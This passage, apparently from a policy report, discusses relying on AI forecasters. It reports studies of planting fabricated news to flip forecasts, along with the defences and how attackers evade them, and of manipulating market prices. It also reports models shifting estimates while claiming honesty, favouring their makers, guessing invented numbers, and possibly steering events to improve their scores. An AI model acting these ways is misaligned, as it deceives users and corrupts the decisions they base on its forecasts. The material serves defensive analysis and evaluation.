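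Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own predictions leads to a stable answer, like the 25% here, if people respond weakly enough and the error measure is suitable. If people respond strongly, there may be no stable answer. In one of their examples, the event always happens when the forecast is below 50% and never happens when it is above, so the corrected forecast swings between 0% and 100% forever.

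### A forecast that picks the outcome

A race between AI companies can have the opposite problem, because more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the chance that some company will fully automate its AI research within a year. If rival companies read a figure of at least 50%, they speed up for fear of being left behind, and the true chance is 90%. If they read a lower figure, they hold back, and the true chance is 10%.

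Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both prove accurate, each with an expected Brier score of 0.09. More evidence about the technology can't show which one to publish, because the published forecast determines how likely the outcome is. Whoever runs the forecaster is choosing between a race and restraint, perhaps without realising it, and an excellent track record doesn't help them choose.

Several different forecasts can each prove accurate even without a sudden switch at 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction, and their response varies smoothly with it. If the AI predicted a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, that would become the actual chance.

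The Oxford scholar Carissa Véliz warns about this kind of power in her 2026 book, *Prophecy*. The Kirkus review quotes her claim that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". Harford cites her remark that you can be sure where someone will be tomorrow only if you make them be there, and is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. Her warning fits the race well but hardly applies to the agency deciding whether to hire 20 specialists, because Congress is unlikely to vote differently over one agency's private estimate. It would apply if the agency published the estimate and lobbyists used it as evidence that the bill was doomed.

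### What scoring rules reward

Forecasters normally get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but the proof assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. In the hospital example, announcing 25% is honest and has an expected score of 0.188. Announcing 32% has a better (lower) expected score of 0.177, although the true risk is then only 21%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it frightens hospitals into making an attack less likely, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

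Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule of the usual kind, designed to reward honest forecasts, has this fault in some situations, including some where only one forecast would come true. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But that rule rewards accuracy very unevenly, so a forecaster might have a strong incentive to be accurate near 67% and almost none near 50%. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no rule can keep the error that small. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

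The bank example is worse than described in the paper. Under the paper's formula, a forecast of 100% has the lowest (best) expected Brier score, and it makes a run about 95% likely. Its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. A forecaster optimized only for its expected score would therefore forecast 100% and probably cause a run.

There seems to be no evidence that today's language-model forecasters improve their scores by influencing the events they forecast. Training on past questions can't teach this directly, since no forecast can change a past event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways it could still arise. A model might compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or competition between vendors might favour systems whose forecasts happen to influence events in ways that improve their scores. A vendor with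 a large audience could rise up a leaderboard this way without anyone intending it.

Hudson also discusses forecasts that a client uses to choose between options. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 25%, and the client will take whichever gets the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the client to A. A forecaster who reports only 20% for A sends the client to B instead, and can earn a better score because B's outcome is easier to predict. Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each one only for beating the other, so that neither gains by steering the client towards an easier question. Hudson proves that this works when both forecasters know the true chances, and it also worked in small experiments with trained models. The method is promising for a funder that buys many conditional forecasts, but nobody has tested it on real decisions.

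As a simpler check before publishing, an official can ask the forecaster how likely the event would be after an announcement of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and look for announcements that would match the resulting probability. If there is one match, the official can publish it along with the risk if nobody acts. If there are two, as in the race, officials should decide openly which outcome they want, because the forecaster can't make that choice for them. Officials should also judge and pay forecasters on questions whose outcomes the forecasts are unlikely to influence.

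### Planted news

Someone who wants a different decision can tamper with the forecaster's evidence. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested an attack that was about the weakest they could think of. The attacker knows the question but nothing about the model or its searches, and publishes one invented news report before the forecast. They tested five leading models on 183 questions about share prices and 308 questions from prediction markets.

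When the fake was among the five passages a model read, it reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of such forecasts on the prediction-market questions. On politics the figure was 88%. Rerunning the share-price questions without the fake reversed 17% of forecasts, so some would have changed anyway. But the invented claim clearly caused most of the changes, since a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions on shares, while the fake changed 64%.

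The fake can distort a forecast only if the forecaster finds it. A system that searched once found it in 17% of runs on share prices. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, one by Alur and colleagues and one by xAI, from their published descriptions. These found the fake in about 90% of runs because they search many times and in varied ways. On political questions, the fake led them to reverse 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts, about twice the single-search system's rate. The thorough research that normally makes a system accurate therefore also makes it more vulnerable to this attack.

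Searches may find a fake article even on the open web, which is far larger than the archive of a few thousand passages that the rebuilt systems searched. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) planted articles in a collection of 17.4 million, and searches still returned them 84% of the time because each one was written to fit the question. The study's forecasters used small open models, which are probably easier to fool. One planted article pushed 56% of forecasts across the 50% line and ten pushed 89%, although even balanced articles on the topic could push up to 30%. Tether, the company behind a popular digital currency, did not become insolvent in 2025, but five fakes raised the forecast probability that it would from 15% to 95%.

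A forecaster's track record would not reveal an attack like this. In Zhang and Stadie's share-price tests, the forecaster got the direction right 48% of the time without the fake and 52% with it. The average changed little because the attackers had to guess the direction beforehand and were right about half the time. When they guessed wrong, the fake lowered accuracy from 50% to 15%, and when they guessed right, it raised accuracy from 46% to 86%. The forecasts a user received would therefore mostly have matched the attackers' guesses.

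Asking the model to spot fakes doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and Stadie showed models one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine news, because a model can't distinguish a real event that happened after its training from an invented one. A story's source also has little effect on models' forecasts. Lu and Zhang found almost the same shift whether they labelled the fakes as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites.

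Technical defences help but have drawbacks. Removing every passage the model suspected cut reversals from 74% to 23%, but also removed a third of the genuine passages. Another defence splits the archive into eight parts, runs a separate forecast on each, and takes the median, so that one fake can affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%. An attacker can get around the first defence by changing one fact in a real article, and around the second by publishing several versions of the story. Using both defences together stopped four planted articles but not sixteen, and changed 29% of decisions on days with no attack. The second defence also requires control of the archive, which systems that search the open web don't have.

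For an important decision, the easiest protection is to find out which claim the forecast depends on and check it at the source. The agency can rerun the question without the most influential article. If its forecast that the AI bill will become law then falls from 40% to 15%, below its 25% threshold for hiring, someone should compare the article with the official record of Congress or telephone the committee. One of the rebuilt systems did some of this checking itself. In 29% of attacked runs, its supervisor model flagged that the event rested on a single report or that other coverage didn't mention it, but it seldom replaced the forecast.

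### Moved prices and leading questions

Many forecasters stay close to the market price when they can see it, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the same in its tests. Anyone who can move the price may therefore be able to move the forecast. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long such price changes last. In a study of 817 markets on the site Manifold, they placed bets that raised some prices by five percentage points and lowered others by five, and they left a third group alone. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days.

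These small markets averaged 27 traders and used play money that traders could convert into charitable donations. The researchers excluded markets where the push would have cost more than 200 units of that money, or $2. A follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave similar results. Markets with more traders, more betting or a matching question on another site were harder to move. A price on a presidential election therefore deserves a good deal of trust, more than a price on an obscure clause in an AI bill, which one person may have moved with $2.

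No published test seems to have given language-model forecasters false prices to measure how much their forecasts change. If a system moved its forecast by four points for every five-point move in the price, a small bet that raised the price by five points could raise the agency's estimate from 22% to 26% and lead it to hire. The agency can guard against this by running the forecaster with and without the price. If the two forecasts fall on different sides of its threshold, it should check how many people traded and whether the price jumped recently, and use the average price over the past month.

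The person who writes the question can also make the forecast misleading. A company that opposes a safety rule might ask whether a court will find by 2028 that an AI model caused mass deaths. Courts are slow, so the forecast will be low even if the danger is high. The forecast may be accurate for the question asked, but the company can present it as an estimate of the danger.

Models' estimates can also shift when the prompt hints at what the answer is for. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run, where the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40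 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots and then revised this to 36 million, while claiming that its answers were honest.

Requests for forecasts often reveal what the user hopes to hear or plans to do. It is safest to leave out the purpose of the request unless the forecaster needs it, for example to advise on a choice between options. Asking the opposite question in a new session helps show whether the wording is affecting the answer. An organization that relies on someone else's forecast should ask to see the exact question and any text that came with it.

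### When the model's maker has a stake

Several tests have checked whether models favour the companies that made them, but none seems to have scored models' forecasts of how a rule would affect those companies.

The closest experiment is another by Betley and colleagues, in which a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the AI bubble would burst. The answer shouldn't depend on which company the user had in mind, yet Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its written reasoning but rarely wrote that the conflict had affected its estimate. Betley and colleagues say the biases were often small, and they warn against ranking companies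 by these results because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discuss bad news about their makers. The study gave the models 206 negative news stories and scored how favourably each model treated each company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than other companies' models did. The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 would mean total praise for the maker and total condemnation of everyone else. Finke and Casper registered their plan in advance, so they are unlikely to have picked an analysis afterwards because its results were flattering or damaging. However, a model that favours its maker in conversation may still give unbiased probabilities.

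A model that shows no bias on one task may still be biased on another. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, a 2026 study of programming, measured how much models preferred their own companies' services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a preference of 19 percentage points when it answered directly and 39 points when it worked as an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed almost no preference when it answered directly and 7 points as an agent. Language-model forecasters work much like agents, so testing only the model's direct answers may miss some of the bias.

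The agency could run its own test by asking forecasters built on two companies' models about both companies. For example, it could ask how likely each company is to have a serious safety incident this year. The forecaster built on Alpha's model might give Alpha 10% and Beta 20%, while the one built on Beta's model gives Alpha 18% and Beta 12%. Each forecaster then puts its own maker's risk eight points lower than the other forecaster does. That pattern could easily be chance on a single question, but not if it appeared on most of fifty unrelated ones. The test doesn't show whether 10% or 18% is right for Alpha, but the agency can act without knowing if both are on the same side of its threshold.

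This comparison will miss a bias that every AI company's model shares, such as a tendency to exaggerate what regulation costs the industry. To detect a shared bias, the agency needs an estimate that doesn't come from a language model, like one from its own rule based on past bills.

### Grading their own work, and guessing

Language models also judge other forecasts, as when a supervisor model reads ten runs or an assistant combines a machine's forecast with an expert's, but they aren't neutral. Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade texts that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to texts labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's agent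 did the reverse on one of two sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

The check is easy, because the user only has to remove the names and put the forecasts in the same format before a model compares them. Style can still reveal who wrote a forecast, so someone should also score the model's past choices against what happened.

Models may also fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses. On a test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). In the firm's October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates exclude questions answered correctly, so a model that answers most questions correctly guesses wrongly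 on a much smaller share of all questions.

A model that doesn't know how often bills at a certain stage become law may guess a base rate of "about 12%" and reason carefully from there. Searching should reduce such guesses, but an invented number looks the same as a real one in the explanation. The user should ask for a source for each number that matters, open it, and rerun the forecast without any unsupported figures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so it is best to mix test questions in with ordinary work.

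### When agreement means little

If five ministries consult five forecasters and all hear 10%, that number may still be poorly supported, because the forecasters may all use the same model, or different models that read the same articles. In that case their errors are correlated, meaning that when one forecast is too low, the others tend to be too low as well.

Suppose $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and right on average. Each has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two have errors with a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average has a variance of

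$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each forecaster's own typical error is 10 points.

| Forecasters | No correlation | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

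The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The same calculation can give an effective number of independent forecasters, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses this formula for groups of AI traders. With $\rho = 0.77$, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten such models would be equivalent to about 1.3.

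*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from a different study, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Part of the 0.77 also reflects chance rather than shared bias, since two perfect forecasters who both give 10% to an event that then happens make the same error. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models from the same developer and models that are individually accurate. So a body that buys the three best forecasters on a leaderboard may get less variety than it expects.

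The problem also affects other kinds of forecasting models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combination of disease-forecasting models improved on a simple baseline by 34%. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the improvement would have been 97%.

Before treating agreement among their forecasters as evidence, the ministries should check which model and articles each forecaster used and whether each was given the same market price. A single planted article could distort all five forecasts. If all five ministries then act on the forecast, they may also change the event, as the hospitals and the racing companies did.

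A forecaster that makes different mistakes from the others can be worth adding even if it is less accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best combination of models on questions from a Metaculus tournament. The hardest model to replace was Grok 4, which ranked only third by itself but had errors unlike the others'. In the table, ten highly correlated models have a typical error of 8.9 points, and adding ninety more lowers it only to 8.8. If the agency instead averages the ten models' forecast with its own rule based on past bills, the error falls to about 8.2. The rule helps even though its own typical error is 12 points, because its correlation with the models is only 0.2.

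## Dividing the work between the forecaster and people

Averaging a forecast with the agency's own rule takes only arithmetic. More often, an official reads the forecast, compares it with their own opinion and decides which to follow. People tend to do this badly, and giving them the final say often makes a good forecaster's results worse.

### How people treat advice from a machine

People quickly lose faith in a formula once they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which participants predicted how well business students had done or ranked American states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a formula's forecasts or a person's (usually their own) would determine their cash bonus. The formula was more accurate in every study. On the airline task, it was off by about four places out of 50, while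 people were off by eight or nine. Yet participants who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that tested this, the same was true even of those who had seen it beat the person. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did little to reduce their confidence in that person.

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often trust its advice more than advice from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, and let them revise their guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. However, a group of 70 US national security professionals largely ignored both kinds of advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than those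 of ordinary people who had the algorithm's advice. That comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

An office that adopts a language-model forecaster may therefore trust it too much at first and too little later. Mistakes will appear within weeks, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns 80% probability to many events that don't happen. Showing staff that their own mistakes are larger may not help. In the 2015 studies, 83% of the participants who saw both records had seen the formula do better.

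Giving people some control over a formula's forecasts can make them more willing to use it. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) had 288 people predict school students' test results. When participants had to use the formula's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the formula. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and they changed the forecasts by less than 5 points on average. They also made smaller errors than the group that couldn't adjust, because more of them used the formula. In later experiments, a tighter limit on adjustments didn't make people less likely to choose the formula, and limited adjustments led to better results over time than unlimited ones.

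### When a person has the final say

An AI assistant can improve an ordinary person's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea the next month. One group consulted an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to reason like a superforecaster. That group's errors were 24% smaller than those of a control group, which had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

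A third group had an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and their errors were 28% smaller. Its own forecast of arrivals by sea was nearly six times the true number, so participants must have got something from it besides good figures. Which of the two groups did better depends on one odd question about Bitcoin. Without it, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The trial shows that AI helped these people, but it doesn't show that they forecast better with the AI than the AI would have alone.

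Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with AI to each working alone across 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision.

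In one team's work on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same team's work on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A forecaster that matches superforecasters is probably better than most officials on short-term political questions, so giving officials the final say will tend to make the forecasts less accurate. The agency's staff are probably better than the forecaster on the agency's own affairs, such as how fast it can recruit. The experiments date from before mid-2023 and include tasks such as classifying images, so the direction of their results is a better guide than the size.

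The poor results may also come partly from the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of 74 papers had told any participants the right answers as they went along. People and AI together tended to do better in those. The difference was largest when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by about 0.30 with feedback and fell short by 0.31 without it. No experiment varied the feedback on purpose, so something else may explain the gap. Feedback is still a plausible cause, because an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, and they need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

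The best evidence from real workplaces comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating job applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire anyone. Those who more often chose a yellow over a green, or a red over either, hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. At the firms that also measured output, these exceptions did not raise productivity. However, the researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who had overruled the test.

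Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Jon Kleinberg and others in which an algorithm outperformed judges at deciding which arrestees to hold before trial. That work compares judges with an algorithm, so it doesn't show what happens when judges see a forecast and overrule it.

### Letting arithmetic do the mixing

In the earlier example, the agency's own rule improved the average of ten language models although it was less accurate than any of them. A simple condition shows when a weaker forecaster helps in this way. Suppose the existing forecast has a typical error of $\sigma_1$ (the square root of its Brier score), a second forecast has a larger typical error of $\sigma_2$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If neither is too high or too low on average, giving the second forecast a small weight helps whenever

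$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models had a Brier score of 0.095, much worse than the existing forecasts' 0.076. By the formula, that model could still help if the correlation was below about 0.89. A weighted combination of the existing forecasts and all four models scored 0.073, an improvement of 3.35%.

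The models added almost nothing on Polymarket, where many people bet, and more on the smaller site Manifold. Across markets and crowds, their combined weight fell from 20% where the fewest people took part to 3% where the most did. Showing the models the existing forecast beforehand cut their contribution by about half.

These models were small and couldn't search, so a modern forecaster should add more. But the questions had already resolved, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. On 1,173 later questions, the estimated gain was about as large, but too uncertain to rule out no gain.

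The same arithmetic applies when the weaker forecaster is an official. If the official's typical error is 1.3 times the language model's, including the official's forecast helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.77. Officials should write down their forecasts before seeing the model's, since anyone who has just read "40%" will find it hard to arrive at 15% independently. If the model's forecast gets 80% of the weight and the official's gets 20%, those two forecasts combine to 35%, so the official can adjust the model's forecast but not override it.

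### How good an override has to be

An override does replace the forecast. Suppose a forecaster is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no calls, and staff reverse 20 of them. If $k$ of those 20 were errors, the staff correct $k$ calls and spoil the other $20-k$, so the number right is

$$80 + k - (20-k) = 60 + 2k.$$

Staff gain only if $k$ is more than 10. A fifth of the forecaster's calls are errors, so staff who reversed calls at random would catch four errors and finish with 68 right. To gain anything, they must find errors at more than two and a half times that rate.

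If a forecaster is right 80% of the time, then before anyone looks at the details of a case, the odds are four to one that its call is right. A reason to override it therefore has to be more than four times as common when the forecaster is wrong as when it is right. For a forecaster that is right 90% of the time, the reason has to be more than nine times as common. Most hunches don't meet that standard, though a fact as decisive as a broken leg easily does.

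Reversing a forecaster's calls on a hunch can do harm even when the hunch is informative. Suppose a forecaster gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no calls right, and an official has a bad feeling about 30% of the wrong calls and 15% of the right ones. Reversing every call that feels wrong would correct 6 and spoil 12, leaving 74 right. A bad feeling should lower the official's confidence in a call from 80% to 67%, but it doesn't justify reversing the call, which is still more likely to be right than wrong.

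### What philosophers say about deference

Philosophers have long debated whether an expert's opinion should replace your own reasons or be added to them. Linda Zagzebski argues for replacement, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view "AI preemptionism" when the expert is an AI. The main argument for it is that if an authority is right more often than you are, adding your own reasons will only make you less accurate. Tiwari and colleagues show that this isn't always true, because a weaker source can correct a stronger one. But the argument is much closer to the truth when people combine the expert's opinion with their own reasons in their heads.

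Lange rejects replacement for other reasons. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. If most of what they read also comes from such systems, they may be unable to notice when one has gone wrong. And someone who gives up their own reasons and accepts an unexplained answer has no reasons left. This last objection is weaker for language-model forecasters because they write out their reasoning, although the written reasoning can omit what actually determined the forecast.

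Lange instead proposes treating the system's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, the user defers to the system unless the question is outside its tested domain, it shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the system may have missed.

The first two exceptions are sound, but the others are too easy to claim. On AI policy, almost anyone can find a respected expert who disagrees with the forecast. If that expert forecasts as well as the system does, averaging the two forecasts is better than setting the system's aside. Almost any official can also believe they know something the system missed, as the hiring managers may well have.

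### An override rule

An organization that uses a forecast as its default can set a rule that allows useful overrides and discourages others. It could start by letting staff move any forecast by up to five percentage points without giving a reason, since people are more willing to use a formula when they have some control. The agency's hiring threshold is 25%, so a change that small can affect its decision only when the forecast is between 20% and 30%. If the original forecast was right, the expected loss from changing the decision is at most 5% of the $8 million that hiring early could save, or $400,000.

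For any larger change, a named official should write down the new probability and the reason for it before anyone knows the outcome. The reason must include a specific fact that the forecaster lacked and that a colleague could check. For example, "The committee's chair told our liaison officer on Tuesday that there will be no hearing before August" would qualify, but "The bill has lost momentum" would not.

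Staff then check whether the fact is already in the forecaster's notes and, if it isn't, rerun the question with the fact included. Lange also suggests asking the system for an updated assessment. If the new forecast moves most of the way to the official's number, the agency can use it without an override. If it barely moves, the official should read the explanation before insisting. If a fact is too confidential to give to an outside vendor, a second official should approve the override. A forecast that rests on a misread question or a planted article is void, so staff should correct the problem and rerun the forecast.

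Finally, someone other than the official who overrode a forecast should score the override. Suppose staff lower 20 forecasts from 40% to 15%. Their changes improve the Brier score if five or fewer of the 20 events happen, because the break-even rate is 27.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The scorer should tell staff the results, because without feedback they can't learn when to trust their own judgment over the forecaster's.

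A small number of overrides won't show whether staff improve on the forecaster. Suppose staff reverse 20 yes-or-no calls. If their reversals are right only half the time in the long run, they add nothing, yet there is about a one-in-four chance that 12 or more of the 20 will be right. Staff who are right 60% of the time in the long run have about the same chance of getting 10 or fewer right. Telling the two groups apart with reasonable confidence takes around 100 overrides. The agency will never face 100 hiring decisions like this one, so it should apply the same rule to its short-term questions about Congress and pool the results.

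### Reasons for people to keep forecasting

The staff should still make some forecasts themselves, even if their overrides turn out to be worthless. Harford points out that experts and language models are both good at justifying their answers, and that a prediction tests their explanations. An official who writes down 15% in January will learn by July whether they understood Congress as well as they thought. They would learn much less about their own understanding by only reading the forecaster's 40%.

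Another reason for people to keep forecasting is to maintain their skill. Lange worries that specialists who always defer to a system will lose the ability to check its answers. The override rule depends on that ability, because someone has to recognise when a fact is decisive. The worry is plausible, though Lange doesn't measure this loss among forecasters. The agency can guard against it with little extra work by having staff forecast one question in five before they see the machine's answer. These forecasts also provide the data for setting the weights when human and machine forecasts are averaged.

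People's forecasts are also useful to language-model forecasters. Many of these models stay close to market prices, which come from people betting on what they know. If those people start copying the models instead, the prices will contain less independent information.

Lange distinguishes the moral argument for human control, which concerns responsibility and autonomy, from the argument that people catch errors. If the log of overrides shows no benefit, the argument about errors gets weaker, but the moral argument doesn't, because someone still has to answer for the decision and explain it to the people it affects. That person can be responsible without changing the forecast. For example, a minister can accept a forecast, explain why it was reasonable to rely on it, and take the blame if the decision goes wrong.

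### The two decisions, check by check

The table takes the agency's decision about hiring 20 specialists and the government's decision about a 60–90 day wait through the same checks.

| Check | Hiring 20 specialists | Imposing the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Could a forecast change the choice? | Yes, if the plausible answers fall on both sides of 25% | Partly; the threshold could be 6% or 30% |
| Is there a simple rule to compare it with? | Yes, the share of similar bills that became law | No, there are no close past cases |
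| Do past patterns still hold? | Uncertain; recent and older bills may differ | Doubtful; AI may be speeding up its own development |
| Is there a record on such questions? | Yes, on short-term politics | No |
| Does the record carry over to AI? | Mostly, because the question is political | No; forecasters have underestimated what AI can do |
| Is a causal forecast necessary? | No; hiring won't affect the vote | Yes |
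| Is the event rare or distant? | No | Yes |
| Could the forecast change the event, or could others distort it? | Little risk if the agency keeps it private and checks its sources | Yes; companies would react, and some make the underlying models |
| Level of reliance | Default | Advice |

### Why the agency can use a default

The agency can use the forecaster's track record to decide how much to rely on it, because the agency's question closes within six months, has a clear answer and resembles those in the public tournaments. It is still unclear whether the forecaster beats the agency's own rule on questions about Congress, but a test on 200 short-term questions could settle this. If the agency hasn't run that test by January, it should treat the forecast only as advice this time.

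The agency also has to be careful about what it counts as a similar bill. Bills that haven't become law when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to start again, even if a committee approved them in 2026. The success rate of bills that have already got through committee would therefore overstate their chances. The agency should check that the forecaster has allowed for this.

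Suppose the forecaster gives 40% and the official responsible wrote down 15% beforehand. The weighted average is 35%, so the agency hires by default. Then the liaison officer reports the conversation with the committee's chair. Staff rerun the question with that information, which lowers the forecast to 18% and the average to about 17%. The agency waits and records the reason in the log.

That possibility is why the forecast should not be binding. Agency staff talk to people in Congress and sometimes hear things that no search will find. If the 18% forecast is right, hiring anyway would cost about $560,000 more on average than waiting. Staff could also override the forecast badly, but nobody yet knows how often.

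If the agency logged about 100 overrides and most had made the forecasts worse, it would be justified in making the forecast binding for routine questions. It should go back to treating the forecast as advice if the vendor replaces the model without rerunning the tests, if forecasts of committee votes start to err in the same direction, or if the forecaster no longer beats the simple rule.

### Why the government should treat its forecast as advice

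To decide on the wait, the government needs a causal forecast of how much the wait would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster correctly put the chance of catastrophe without a wait at 15%. In the earlier example, the loss is 3 units from the wait and 100 from a catastrophe. The government should impose the wait if it averts half of the expected loss from catastrophe, but not if it averts a tenth. The other checks also count against relying on the forecaster for this decision, but this one would be enough to rule it out even if the forecaster had a perfect record.

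The forecast is still useful as advice, because it shows how effective the wait would have to be. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the smallest share of the loss that the wait must avert:

$$e > \frac{C}{pL}.$$

This is 60% at a 5% risk, 20% at a 15% risk, and 7.5% at a 40% risk. Officials can then ask people who test AI models whether two or three extra months could plausibly achieve that much. The testers will be uncertain too, but they know what they would do with the time.

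Better evidence about the effect of the wait would change the answer more than a better forecaster would. Trials in which companies randomly gave some models longer testing would help, especially if the extra time uncovered serious faults. If such evidence showed that the wait would prevent at least 30% of the loss, the threshold would be no higher than 10%. A government whose plausible estimates of the risk were all above 10% could then act without choosing among them. If the estimates ran from 2% to 15%, it would still have to use its own judgment.

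A binding rule would be a particularly bad idea here. If a forecast above 6% automatically stopped companies from using their new models, those companies would have a reason to plant reassuring news or influence how officials worded the question. A rival that wanted to slow them down would have a reason to try to push the forecast up.

The government could give the forecaster more authority over narrower questions within the same policy. Suppose the government imposes the wait and has to judge, for each new model, whether 60 days will be enough for outside testers to finish. That question comes up repeatedly, and the answer is known within months. If the forecasts prove accurate over enough cases, the government could use them by default to schedule the testers, while legislators still decide whether to require a wait at all.
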